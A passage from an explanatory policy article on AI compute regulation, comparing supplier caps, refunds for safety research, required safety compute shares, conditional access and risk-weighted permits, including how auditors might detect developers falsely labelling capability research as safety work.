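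The 51 per cent figure is not a forecast for the AI Futures Project's proposal either, because Gan's plan takes compute from customers, while a 70 per cent minimum for customers would give them more and take it from capability research. Which source is better depends partly on how much compute the developer already uses for research. In the model, the developer loses less by taking compute from research than from customers once research uses more than about 64 per cent of the total. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may be above that level, so Gan concludes that it should probably get the compute for extra safety work by slowing its capability research.

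### What counts as safety work?

In Gan's model, the regulator can see what every chip is doing and the developer doesn't want to cheat. Real developers don't keep the records this kind of oversight would need. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, which describes planning compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, promising to have independent auditors assess their internal controls. Those auditors might one day check how developers divide their compute, but the accord doesn't require developers to use any of that compute for safety.

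Even with better records, someone would have to decide which research counts as safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more faithfully may make it less likely to cause harm, but it will also make it more useful to customers. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability in this way, and expects developers to understand the mix much better than any regulator.

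Gan finds that not knowing whether safety research also improves capabilities matters more than not knowing how well it works. In one set of tests, a regulator without the first piece of information could end up with a chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator's. When safety research did not improve capabilities, misjudging how productive it was or how long its results stayed useful raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 points.

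Refunds are especially vulnerable to false claims because they pay developers for each successful claim. In the earlier example, an honest developer pays 160 in total and a careless one pays 200. Suppose a third developer spends 10 on making ordinary research look like safety work and gets the full refund of 100, so it pays only 110. If auditors catch false claims with probability *p* and only refuse the refund, cheating costs 110 + 100 × *p* on average. Honesty is cheaper only if they catch more than half of all false claims. An additional fine of 100 would lower that threshold to a quarter, though a large fine would also worry honest developers whose work was hard to classify.

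The AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish the results of their required safety research and most of the code. A developer that used the compute reserved for safety to do capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly need to check that the developer had published the work, and could worry less about whether to classify it as safety or capability research. The requirement would start at about 5 per cent of compute, low enough to do little harm if developers wasted or misused all of it.

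A government could also pay refunds only for published research. The AI Futures Project admits that developers might then avoid testing their best models and methods for fear of revealing them, which could make the research less useful. Under the proposal, developers could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design, and ask auditors for further exceptions. Publication also suits research better than everyday precautions, because a developer that published every detail of its security would help thieves.

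Classification is less of a problem for conditional access if the standard covers things an inspector can see, such as locked server rooms and vetted staff. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes draft American guidance from 2026 that could eventually supply such a standard. Secure data centers are useful, but they address only some of the dangers people fear from advanced AI. Evaluators setting risk multipliers would have the much harder task of judging how dangerous a developer's next model was likely to be.

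### What is left of the supplier cap's advantage

A supplier cap is cheaper to administer mainly because a regulator can count chips without checking what they are used for. As the table shows, all four designs require the regulator to check.

| Design | What suppliers' records can show | What someone must check at the developer or data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Chips sold and surcharge paid | How much the safety work reduced expected harm |
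| Approved buyers | Who bought or rented the chips | Whether the buyer still meets the standard |
| Risk-weighted permits | Compute rented from each provider | The size of each run and the quality of the safeguards |
| Required shares | Total compute sold or rented to the developer | What the developer used each part for |

A refund preserves more of the original administrative saving than the other options, because only companies that claim one need an inspection. Suppose a permit adds $40,000 to the price of a chip and the refund is half of that. A developer with 100,000 chips could claim $2 billion and would willingly pay for a thorough audit. A university laboratory with 50 chips could claim $1 million, and would not apply if the audit cost nearly that much. The regulator might then deal with about twenty chip suppliers and a handful of large developers. Careful small users would unfairly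 pay the full surcharge, but the government could exempt small users and accept some cheating.

Conditional access would mean many more inspections if every buyer needed approval, though a government could require approval only for large orders. Required shares could apply only to the five to ten leading developers. Either limit would keep the number of companies manageable, but the regulator would have to know far more about each one than how many chips it bought.

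Rewarding safety adds less administrative work under a run cap than under a supplier cap. Inspectors enforcing a run cap already need access to developers' data centres and records to find out how large each run was, so they could examine safeguards on the same visits. The reward therefore narrows the administrative gap between the two caps, and the gap might nearly disappear if the run cap were so high that only a few companies could break it.

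The supplier cap still provides a better fallback. If auditors approved worthless safety work, the government would waste money on refunds, but the number of chips would stay under the cap. If evaluators made the same mistake with risk-weighted permits or an adjustable run cap, they would let careless developers do more training.
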